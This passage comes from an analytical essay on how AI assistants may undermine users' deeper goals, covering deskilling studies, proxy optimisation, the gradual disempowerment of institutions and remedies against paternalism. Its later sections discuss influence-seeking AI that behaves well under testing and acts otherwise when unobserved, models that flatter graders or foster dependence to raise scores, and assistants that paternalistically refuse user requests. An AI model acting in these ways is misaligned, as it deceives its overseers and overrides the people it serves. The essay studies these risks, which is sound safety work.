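Mara also wants to be someone who works things out, which takes persistence as well as knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested both in three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading comprehension questions in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the correct answer on request, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems.

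Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
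| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they avoided this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

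In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The groups had performed similarly at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference.

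Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people gave up sooner. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never work alone may also fail to discover what they are capable of. A simpler possibility is that participants were annoyed to lose a tool they had just been using. The second experiment partly controlled for this by giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it, but that sidebar held only solutions they had already seen.

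Nobody knows whether the effect lasts beyond the session or grows with daily use. If it does last, it would matter a lot to Mara, who asks for the answer at night because an exercise takes 10 units of effort and she values the later benefit at only 7.5. Suppose that each exercise she works through herself makes the next one 0.5 units easier. After six, the effort would be down to 7, and she would choose to do the work without any special resolve. If she takes the answers instead, the effort stays at 10 and may come to feel like 11 or 12. She needs the most willpower at the beginning, when an assistant is also most tempting.

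This loop affects her second-order desire as well as her skill, because each evening of ready answers could make her less likely to act on her interest in the problem. Liu and colleagues did not ask participants whether they wanted to be persistent. Many people who skip a fraction problem in a paid online study have no such wish, and have lost nothing they care about.

### Experienced doctors

Learners may fail to gain a skill, and experts can lose one they already have. The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure.

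Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that they compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

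A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
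|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed in any phase.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both have wide margins of error, and either is compatible with a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors. The experienced doctors in Norway also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. In Poland, the system remained in routine use, and doctors used to its prompts may have looked less carefully when it was off. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability, and it might disappear quickly. The studies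 make deskilling a real possibility in this field, but they do not establish that it happens.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) is a year-long study of how specialists in radiation treatment for cancer at one hospital worked with an AI system that helps plan the treatment. Doctors, physicists and other specialists have to agree on each plan, and one participant said the field has "no undo buttons". Denton and colleagues summarise the result as early gains in productivity and a gradual erosion of expertise.

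This qualitative study of one hospital can't show how much expertise people lost or how common such losses are, but unlike the experiments on learning, it followed people through a year of real work. It also suggests why such losses, which the paper calls "asymptomatic" harms, are easy to miss. A hospital that measured only productivity would have seen an improvement.

### When losing a skill matters

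People's aims don't depend on many of the skills they lose, such as the traveller's ability to navigate by the stars. Developers, for example, once had to remember a lot of exact syntax. Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI tools spread, remembering syntax will matter less and designing whole systems will matter more. If the assistant let Mara stop memorising syntax and she used the time to learn design, she would be working on something closer to her aim.

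Some skills matter because others build on them. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that people who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. Beginners often can't tell which tasks teach skills they will need later and which are just chores, so they are badly placed to decide what to delegate when that decision matters most.

Other skills matter because people need them to supervise the AI. The participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code.

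People can also value the same skill for different reasons. Suppose an AI system raises adenoma detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, but relying on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group gain if doctors use it in more than 60% of procedures. A doctor whose aim is to prevent cancer could accept that trade and let her unaided skill decline, but one who also wants to be an excellent diagnostician in her own right would lose something this calculation doesn't include.

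Losing a skill therefore subverts a person's aim when the aim depends on the skill and the person would not have accepted the loss if they had foreseen it. Willing delegation does not subvert an aim in this way. A novelist who has an assistant prepare her tax return knows she will never learn to do it herself, and doesn't mind. Mara's case is different if she believes she is learning, and her finished exercises and good marks seem to confirm it.

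An assistant can also help people build skills, although the evidence is weaker than promoters suggest. Denton and colleagues note that tutoring programs improved learning before generative AI existed, and that there are early signs that well-designed generative tools can too. In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by Liu and colleagues, practising with GPT-4 made students worse at working unaided. A version designed to tutor them only partly reduced the harm.

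That is a modest success, because a good tutor should leave students better off than no tutor would. The people who asked for hints in the fractions experiment likewise did only about as well as those who had no AI. More encouragingly, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection performed better colonoscopies afterwards. A system that marks a growth while the trainee is looking at it may teach the trainee what to look for. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, and the inexperienced doctors in Norway showed no clear lasting gain.

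For Mara, the useful distinction is whether the help leaves her something to work out. An explanation of an error message may save her an hour of frustration and still leave her to fix the fault. If she has the AI fix every fault, she loses the practice that seems to have taught Shen and Tamkin's participants the most. On any single evening, both kinds of help will look equally good to her.

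## Does greater capability make subversion more likely?

A more capable assistant makes fewer mistakes in Mara's code and explains things more clearly, so one might expect it to serve her aims better too. The argument that it is more likely to subvert them has four premises:

1. Developers and users steer AI systems by what they can measure soon.
2. The harder a system optimises such a measure, the further the measure drifts from the aim behind it.
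3. The more reliable a system is, the less people check it.
4. Using the system changes the judgement people would need to notice the drift and correct it.

The conclusion is that subversion grows with capability unless something counteracts it. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything will.

### Steering by what people can measure soon

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". Someone who wants to win a person's vote can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help that person work out whether the candidate would bring about the society they want, because trial and error can't show whether the help succeeded. Similarly, whether people feel less uncertain is easier to measure than whether they know more. People already find measurable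 goals easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the difference because it can search through far more strategies.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that organisations that chase short-term measures tend to lose out. A company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that grows sustainably, and a company that maximises short-term customer retention loses customers in the long run. Ngo thought chasing measures helps an organisation only when its success depends on people who look at the measures rather than at reality.

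Christiano answered that long-term survival, profit and user numbers are easy to measure too. A company can pursue all of them for decades without serving its customers' deeper aims. Ngo's reply is therefore strongest when customers eventually find out whether the product served those aims. A tutoring company whose pupils keep failing exams will lose business, but a companion app can keep its users for years while their friendships weaken.

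Ngo has since described a similar problem himself in a 2026 essay, *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency tend to be "legible and quantifiable", while economists struggle to capture the longer-term benefits of autonomy, which is roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. His examples include American manufacturing, which moved abroad because that was efficient and left even most military supply chains dependent on Chinese production. The essay is mostly about economics and does not retract his earlier reply. But if a country can overlook this loss of autonomy for decades, a company that makes the same mistake may also take a long time to lose out to competitors.

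Ngo also distinguished measurements used to train a system from those used to decide whether to keep it in use. Training needs huge amounts of feedback, so each piece has to be cheap. The decision needs far fewer results, so developers can use slower and more expensive checks. An assistant trained on Mara's ratings would have had no practice at gaming a year-long study of what she can do without help, so the study could expose the problem.

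Christiano expected developers to start optimising for the slower checks as well. He argued that if training can already handle feedback that takes anywhere from a second to a month, two years isn't much further. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, but two years is only 24 times as long as a month. However, a developer who waits two years for each result gets few attempts, which makes slow checks hard to game. These checks protect people only if someone carries them out, and none of the five experiments on changing people's views and motives measured a long-term aim.

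Recent progress also fits the premise. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So an assistant's help with Mara's exercises may improve faster than its help with deciding what to do with her life.

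### When a stronger optimiser does harm

A growing gap between a measure and an aim doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. Suppose a company tries many versions of a tutor and keeps the one with the highest score. Each version's score is the sum of its teaching quality and its pull, meaning anything else that keeps people using it, such as teasers. Quality and pull are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, quality and pull each account for half of the winner's score.

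| Versions tried | Winner's quality | Winner's pull | Benefit to Mara if a unit of pull costs her 0.5 | Benefit to Mara if a unit of pull costs her 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | −1.7 |

The score exceeds the quality by more in each successive row, but whether a stronger search helps or hurts Mara depends on how harmful the pull is. If it is fairly harmless, she benefits. The argument therefore holds only if, beyond some point, the easiest ways to raise the measure do more harm than good. That was true of the video clips in the two-system model, where Mara's benefit peaked and then fell as the platform kept raising engagement.

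An important objection is that more capable models also understand people's long-term aims better. Ngo argued that the more general an AI system is, the easier it should be to train it to pursue a vague target, just as people can follow vague instructions. He doubted that a system could be clever enough to outwit a whole society yet unable to learn what people meant.

Christiano agreed that such systems would understand what they were doing. He worried that developers choose between systems by their results, and that a system that does what people want can get much the same results as one that does whatever people will rate highly. Ngo thought training would more naturally produce a system that does what people want, because a model sees people's instructions throughout training but may have no concept of a rating. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks in how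 people evaluate them.

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as training went on, which supports Christiano. But the best results on flattery and similar behaviour improved during 2026, even as models became more capable. This suggests that developers' choices about what to measure and correct can matter more than capability. Neither finding isolates the effect of capability. To do that, researchers would have to train models of different strengths on the same feedback, with the same safety measures, and compare how well they served people's long-term aims.

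### How much work passes between checks

The experiments on vigilance suggest that people check a system less when it has rarely failed them. People also have fewer chances to check a more capable agent, because it can do more work before handing anything over.

METR measures this capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long in a year.

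Suppose a project takes a skilled person 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. Someone who delegated it to an AI in one-hour tasks and looked only at finished work would have 1,800 chances to notice that the project no longer served its purpose, but only 67 if each task took 27 hours.

Real work usually involves more frequent checks than that. A model that fails half the time needs close supervision, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in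 one area. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

People may also catch more problems by reviewing a plan and the finished product than by clicking through every step, since Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single permission requests.

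But a longer task contains more decisions that the person never sees. If Mara hands over an hour of work at a time, she decides every hour what to do next, whereas if she hands over three days, the agent chooses most of the steps and which difficulties to avoid. In Chin and colleagues' framework, the agent has begun to set tactical goals as well as carry out operational ones. A final test can show that the program works, but not whether the agent's choices served Mara's reason for writing it.

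### Whether people can change course

The obvious reply is that people can change tools. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Mara can try another assistant. Ngo argued that societies generally restrict technologies that prove harmful, and that an unprecedented harm should bring unprecedented support for stopping it.

Christiano accepts that people will cope for a while by recognising problems, improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. He expects this to fail once the system becomes too complex for people to repair by their own reasoning. They would then need AI systems to repair it, and would have to judge those systems by something easy to measure. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he added that people might eventually be unable to undo the changes because AI systems would be doing most of the work in the world and would not want them undone.

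That forecast is about a very different society. Mara's obstacle is more ordinary. She will switch only if she still wants to be competent and can tell that she isn't becoming so. The premise about judgement matters here, and the evidence for it so far is stronger for skills than for values. In experiments, learners who relied on AI did worse without it, but persuasion had little lasting effect on opinions. Using AI can also improve judgement, for example when a good explanation teaches Mara to spot a fault herself.

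Even if all four premises hold to some degree, more capable systems can do less harm overall. The harm depends on how often a system drifts from a person's aims, how long the drift lasts before someone corrects it, and how much damage it does per day. Suppose a new assistant drifts half as often and does the same damage per day. If people take three times as long to correct it, the harm rises by half. If they take one and a half times as long, the harm falls by a quarter. Nobody has measured these quantities for higher-order goals.

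### Following stated intent and losing options

The argument so far assumes a gap between what a system optimises and what people want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that people can lose control of their future even to truthful systems that do what people intend. Such a system chooses the action it expects the person to judge most consistent with their intention. But the system can also influence that intention, and simplifying what people want may be easier than solving their problems. Mitelut and colleagues argue that people might not notice, because feeling in control is different from being in control.

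They define agency as having several valuable goals to choose from and the ability to achieve the chosen ones. To make this precise, let g₁, g₂ and so on be the goals open to a person at time t, counting only goals that promote well-being. The function f gives each goal a value that reflects both its usefulness and the person's capacity to achieve it. The person's agency is the sum of these values:

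Fₜ = Σ f(gᵢ,ₜ)

After the system takes action a, each goal may have a new value. Adding up the new values gives K:

K(Fₜ, a) = Σ f(gᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

K has a weakness, because a large gain on one goal could justify losing all the others. Mitelut and colleagues therefore add a weight to each goal:

K′(Fₜ, a) = Σ Uᵢ(a) × f(gᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

The weight Uᵢ is 1 if the goal keeps or gains value, and a separate number ζᵢ if it loses value. The table applies this to Mara, with invented values and ζ set to 0.5.

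| | Passing the course | Becoming competent | Being someone who works things out | K | K′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Assistant gives hints | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Assistant writes most of the code | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Assistant writes everything | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

K ranks writing the code above giving hints. K′ ranks hints above writing most of the code, as intended, but ranks writing everything highest. This happens because ζ multiplies a goal's remaining value, so the penalty disappears when no value remains. Mitelut and colleagues want to allow for losses of agency that no gain could outweigh, but this formula can't do so when a goal is lost completely. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each loss would avoid the problem. If the assistant's score fell by an extra point for every point of value Mara lost, writing everything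 would score 14 − 8 = 6.

The definition also treats more valuable options as better, although people often pursue a long-term aim by closing off alternatives, as Mara did when she chose programming over medicine. And it requires someone to decide which goals promote her well-being and how much each is worth. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly evaluate how actions affect people's agency, because people can't predict this well enough. But a system that misjudged what mattered to Mara could undermine her goals while calculating that it was protecting them.

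Their simulations test how easily options disappear. In the first, a person chooses at random between four actions with the same average payoff. One always pays 1, and the others pay 4, 10 or 100 with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. An AI system that learns from watching the results ranks these actions first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. It develops preferences the person doesn't have, only because some payoffs vary more than others.

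In the next two simulations, the value the person places on each action can change. When only random outside influences change these values, the person chooses all four actions at similar rates. Mitelut and colleagues then add a system that recommends the action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value the person places on that action. Each increase is 1/200 as large as the random influences, but over 10,000 steps the person comes to choose only one action.

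The nudges have such a large effect because they accumulate while the random influences mostly cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, random influences of size 1 typically add up to about 100, and nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. This assumes that influences never fade. If each influence kept only 99% of its strength at each step, the nudges could never add up to more than 0.5, while the random influences would typically add up to about 7. The simulation shows what permanent nudges would do, but most of the persuasion measured in real people wore off within months. A nudge that changes Mara's circumstances, such as leaving her course, may last much longer than one that changes her opinion.

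### Firms and states

Institutions also have aims above their immediate targets. A hospital exists to treat the sick, and a democratic government is supposed to serve its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work and thought, which pushes them to meet people's needs even when nobody is steering them.

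A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs police and soldiers who will follow orders, which limits how badly it can treat the population they come from. Most production in the American economy is done by people and for people, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of output and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

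Kulveit and colleagues expect companies, governments and cultures to depend less on people as AI systems take over what people do. If companies need fewer workers, strikes put less pressure on them, and people who earn less have less influence over what companies produce. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens can work, much as states that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they need less from their citizens. Ideologies that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out with the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies without human followers.

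This can happen without any AI system planning it. Companies that keep close human oversight may lose business to faster competitors, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Firms may also stop training people for tasks they expect to automate. If Mara's future employers do this, the junior jobs that would have made her competent may disappear before AI systems can fully do the senior ones.

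A solution in one area can create a problem in another. If the state supports people whose wages have fallen, they become more dependent on it at a time when it needs them less. Companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Economic growth may make everything look healthy, much as Mara's finished exercises do.

Some of these losses are not subversion in the sense used here. A worker who loses bargaining power because a machine is cheaper has been weakened, but not through their own choices or judgement. A government that keeps choosing the better-performing system for each task until it can no longer act on its own priorities is closer to being subverted, as are citizens who rely on AI advisers that teach them to be satisfied with what they get.

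Critics dispute the premise that institutions serve people's interests, because many already serve narrow ones. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want, but the less aligned they are, the less alignment there is for AI to undermine. Norway is one exception to the comparison with oil states. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes.

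Ngo's objections to Christiano also apply here. He pointed out that the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, so they don't have to give in to every competitive pressure. He also noted that governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily, and thought an automated economy might be easier to monitor because planners could track far more of what happens in it.

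Another possible objection is that assistants that truly served people's aims could warn them about the trend and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society might still drift even if each system followed its instructions, because everyone would face the same incentives. An assistant could tell a company's owner that replacing staff will eventually harm everyone, but the owner might do it anyway because competitors will. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people could agree to hold back, and whether AI would make such agreements easier or harder. Kulveit and colleagues identify plausible pressures but do not estimate their strength.

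### Side effects and systems with aims of their own

In the examples so far, subversion is a side effect. The tutoring company wants longer sessions, and the assistant's training favours replies that people rate highly. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. It would be helpful and seem harmless until it could gain more influence by acting otherwise.

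The two kinds of subversion need different premises:

| Premise | Subversion as a side effect | Deliberate subversion |
|---|---|---|
| People steer by what they can measure soon | Needed | Not needed, because the system could score well on a good measure while it waits |
| Harder optimisation moves the measure away from the aim | Needed | Not needed |
| Reliability lowers checking | Needed, or people would correct the drift early | Helpful to the system, which could also hide from checks |
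| Use changes people's judgement | Needed if the harm is to last after people start looking for it | Helpful to the system, which might try to cause the change |
| The system has aims of its own that conflict with people's | Not needed | Needed |
| The system can foresee correction and plan around it | Not needed | Needed |

Predicting deliberate subversion therefore requires a further claim about what training produces. Christiano argues that training could produce influence-seeking systems because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intend. He also finds some reassurance in the fact that training changes a model gradually, so the model may settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He said he did not know how often influence-seeking would arise, but he found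 it very plausible that it would arise by default.

Capability plays a clearer role in subversion than in side effects. A weak system that tried to mislead Mara would often fail, and people would have a good chance of catching it. Christiano argues that to suppress influence-seeking, people or their monitoring systems have to understand something the influence-seeker doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as systems improve. Tests can make the problem worse, because selecting systems that seem well-behaved also rewards those that are good at appearing well-behaved.

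Some cases fall between the two. A model that seeks reward has something like an aim, but that aim is to satisfy its grader rather than gain power over the user. It might encourage Mara's dependence if it predicted that this would raise its score. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that has stopped pursuing the measure at all.

Developers could try to tell whether a tutor is following a flawed measure or pursuing aims of its own by improving the measure. Suppose they stopped rewarding the tutor for long sessions and rewarded it for what pupils could do unaided three months later. If it had wasted Mara's evenings only because long sessions scored well, retraining should reduce the problem. But a tutor with aims of its own might improve just as much while it expected to be tested, so developers would also need to know how it behaves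 when it believes nobody is checking.

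## Protecting higher-order goals without deciding them for people

Rewarding a tutor for what its pupils can do unaided assumes that they want that ability. Mara does, but some of her classmates may only want to pass. The central objection to protecting higher-order goals is that a system that serves someone's deeper goals against their present request has to decide what those goals are. If it gets them wrong, it overrides the person's request without protecting their goals.

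Critics call this paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent.

### When refusing respects Mara

Suppose Mara asks her assistant for a finished program at eleven at night. Whether a refusal would respect her depends on facts that her message may not contain:

- On Sunday she told the assistant to give her only hints until the exam, and tonight she gives no reason for changing her mind. Holding back respects her, because it follows her own decision.
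- She has never mentioned wanting to learn, and the assistant guesses from a file name that this is coursework. Refusing is paternalistic, because it acts on a guess that she could easily have confirmed or corrected.
- She made the rule on Sunday, but she explains that her father is in hospital and the program is due at midnight. Refusing is paternalistic here too, because she has thought about tonight and never meant the rule for a night like this.

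In the second case the assistant could ask. Suppose 30% of the people who send this request would prefer hints on reflection. Each of them loses 4 units if given a finished answer, and each of the others loses 6 if refused. The average loss per person is then 1.2 units if the assistant always answers and 4.2 if it always refuses. Refusing would be better than answering only if more than 60% of people preferred hints. Asking a quick question is better than either if each person loses only 0.5 units by being asked and answers truthfully. But if Mara makes 20 requests in an evening, she would lose 10 units to 20 questions, so the assistant should ask once and remember the answer. It should also ask at a calmer time, because at eleven at night she may say whatever gets her the code.

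Defenders of intervention reply that doing what people ask isn't neutral either. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that current training already settles the difficult questions by default. It measures success at the end of the turn, counts the current user's satisfaction, and makes compliance the assistant's role. In Mara's case, this default favours what she wants when she is tired. Developers therefore can't avoid choosing a default, but that doesn't entitle them to override users. The decision is still Mara's if she can change the default with one sentence.

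Anderson and colleagues accept this limit. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. In this mode, the assistant could disagree with the user, but it would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it. They compare this assistant to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who refuses a child sweets. The therapist is a better model than the parent, because adults choose their therapists and can leave them. However, the people who would benefit most from this mode may never opt in.

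The main remedies differ in how much they require a system to know about the person:

| Remedy | What the system has to know |
|---|---|
| Feedback after the consequences | When the consequences have appeared, and which advice led to them |
| Commitments made in advance | What the person decided, and whether they have really changed their mind |
| Idealised preferences | What the person would want if they knew more and thought longer |
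| Standards for a role | Which role it is in, and what people may expect of that role |
| Protecting options | Which outcomes the person could reach, but not which ones they want |

### Feedback after the consequences

Developers could leave the judgement to users but ask for it later. Simulated hindsight produced better advice in the shopping experiments, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) proposes collecting actual hindsight from users. The team built a browser extension called BITE to do this. When someone discusses one of nine topics with a chatbot, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks them to rate the conversation for accuracy, trust and other qualities. It then checks the emails they open in Gmail for one on the same topic. If more than half of all the words in the email and the conversation appear in both, BITE shows the person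 the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of them. Accuracy ratings changed for 23 and fell for 20. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

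This is weak evidence that delay makes people more critical. Of the five kinds of rating the researchers compared, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). An email on the same topic also doesn't show that the person acted on the advice. But the study does show that developers could collect such feedback during ordinary use, and that some of it would differ from what people say at the time.

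Higher-order goals need a much longer delay than 44 hours. By the time Mara takes her exam, she may have sent 3,000 requests, and one mark can't show which replies helped her and which held her back. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, in which training tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect. Denton and colleagues add that long-term studies are hard to scale up, and that AI is only one of many influences on a person's life. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for automatic methods that use people's writing to predict how they change, which would be cheaper. But a predicted outcome is another proxy, and a model trained on it could learn to raise the prediction without helping the person.

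Nor would late feedback help the soothed Alice, who would rate her assistant highly at any delay.

### Commitments that users can revoke

Mara's Sunday rule is a commitment like that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Ulysses, she should be able to undo her commitment, and designers have to decide how hard that should be.

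Her present bias suggests that a small obstacle may be enough. On an ordinary night, doing the exercise is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 units to her, and taking the answer is worth 0. If she had to wait ten minutes or write down a reason to cancel the rule, and this took 3 units of effort, taking the answer would be worth −3. She would then do the exercise, provided that leaving it unfinished was worse still. On the night her father is in hospital, the exercise might take 25 units of effort, which would make doing it worth −17.5, so she would make the effort to cancel the rule and take the answer. The assistant doesn't have to judge whether her reason is good, because the obstacle stops only weak impulses.

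A stronger version would let her cancel the rule at any time, effective the next morning. Her present bias wouldn't distort that decision, because it would affect only later evenings. She would cancel only if her aims had changed, for instance because she had chosen medicine. But on the night of the emergency, she couldn't cancel the rule in time.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that users could state such commitments by choosing a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Mara could choose the coach for her course and the concierge for her tax return.

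Mara can get around a commitment by opening another company's assistant, and many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after the researchers had told them not to. An old commitment can also trap her, as a chatbot built around Charlie's early preferences would have trapped him. It would help if commitments expired, perhaps at the end of each term, so that she had to decide again whether to keep them.

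The assistant still has to interpret what Alice said, because if it takes a rule like hers literally, it can keep following the rule after the reason for it is gone.

### Idealised preferences

A more ambitious approach would work out what people would want under better conditions. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent system acting for all of humanity. It is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The system would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

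In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. It makes sense to say they want box B. Similarly, if Mara asks for finished programs because she wrongly believes that reading them will prepare her for the exam, it makes sense to say she wants something else.

Yudkowsky also distinguished wishes by their distance from the person's present self, roughly how hard they would be to explain to that person. An assistant's prediction that a wiser Mara would agree is most reliable when an explanation would persuade the present Mara, but then the assistant doesn't need to rely on the prediction, because it can give her the explanation and let her decide. If no explanation would persuade her, the assistant has only its prediction, which she can't check because the wiser Mara doesn't exist.

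Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it far from clear how anyone could put such ideals into practice. They also point out that correcting a false belief makes someone's preferences better informed, but values can also change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, and these changes don't necessarily make them better informed. Better prediction wouldn't solve this problem. A fully informed Mara might love programming if she spent the next year with programmers, and medicine if she spent it in a hospital, so the extrapolation would depend on which year the system assumed she would have.

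Asking what someone would endorse on reflection is still useful for judging a change that has already happened, because the person can then answer. It is riskier to justify an action by guessing what their answer would be.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more modest target. A system that performs a particular role should meet the standards for that role, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant would:

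- admit that it is unsure what the person wants, and not assume that a preference in one setting holds in another;
- help with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best;
- recognise that a person's values can matter more than an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them;
- respect other people's interests.

They think society should negotiate these standards with everyone affected. They also argue that training already works partly this way, since raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or true rather than whether it suits their own lives. Developers could ask raters to apply further standards without first modelling each user's deepest wishes.

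A system's role answers part of the objection about paternalism because the role is public. When Mara opens a tutoring program that her college provides, she can expect it to hold back answers, as she would expect a human tutor to. The same refusal would be out of place in a code editor at work. Both systems need information about their role, but not about what she wants from life.

A general assistant makes this harder, since Mara may use one chat window as a tutor, a secretary and a friend in a single evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a single reward score can suit narrow tasks where people know how to weigh what matters, such as mathematics homework. But homework is a narrow task only if the student wants nothing from it except the answers. The standard that values can outrank requests also leaves the original difficulty of deciding when they do. Standards can rule out clear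 failures, such as flattery or false certainty, more easily than they can determine how to respond to Mara's request at eleven at night.

### Protecting options

Another approach is to keep many possible goals within people's reach, without learning or assuming which ones they have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an AI system that tries to do this.

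In simplified form, a person's power is:

W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

Each V is the probability that the person would reach one possible goal if they tried, allowing for human error and the behavior of the AI system and other people. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes the person can reach reliably. If the person can choose only between two coin tosses, they can reach each of four possible outcomes with a probability of one half, and their power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

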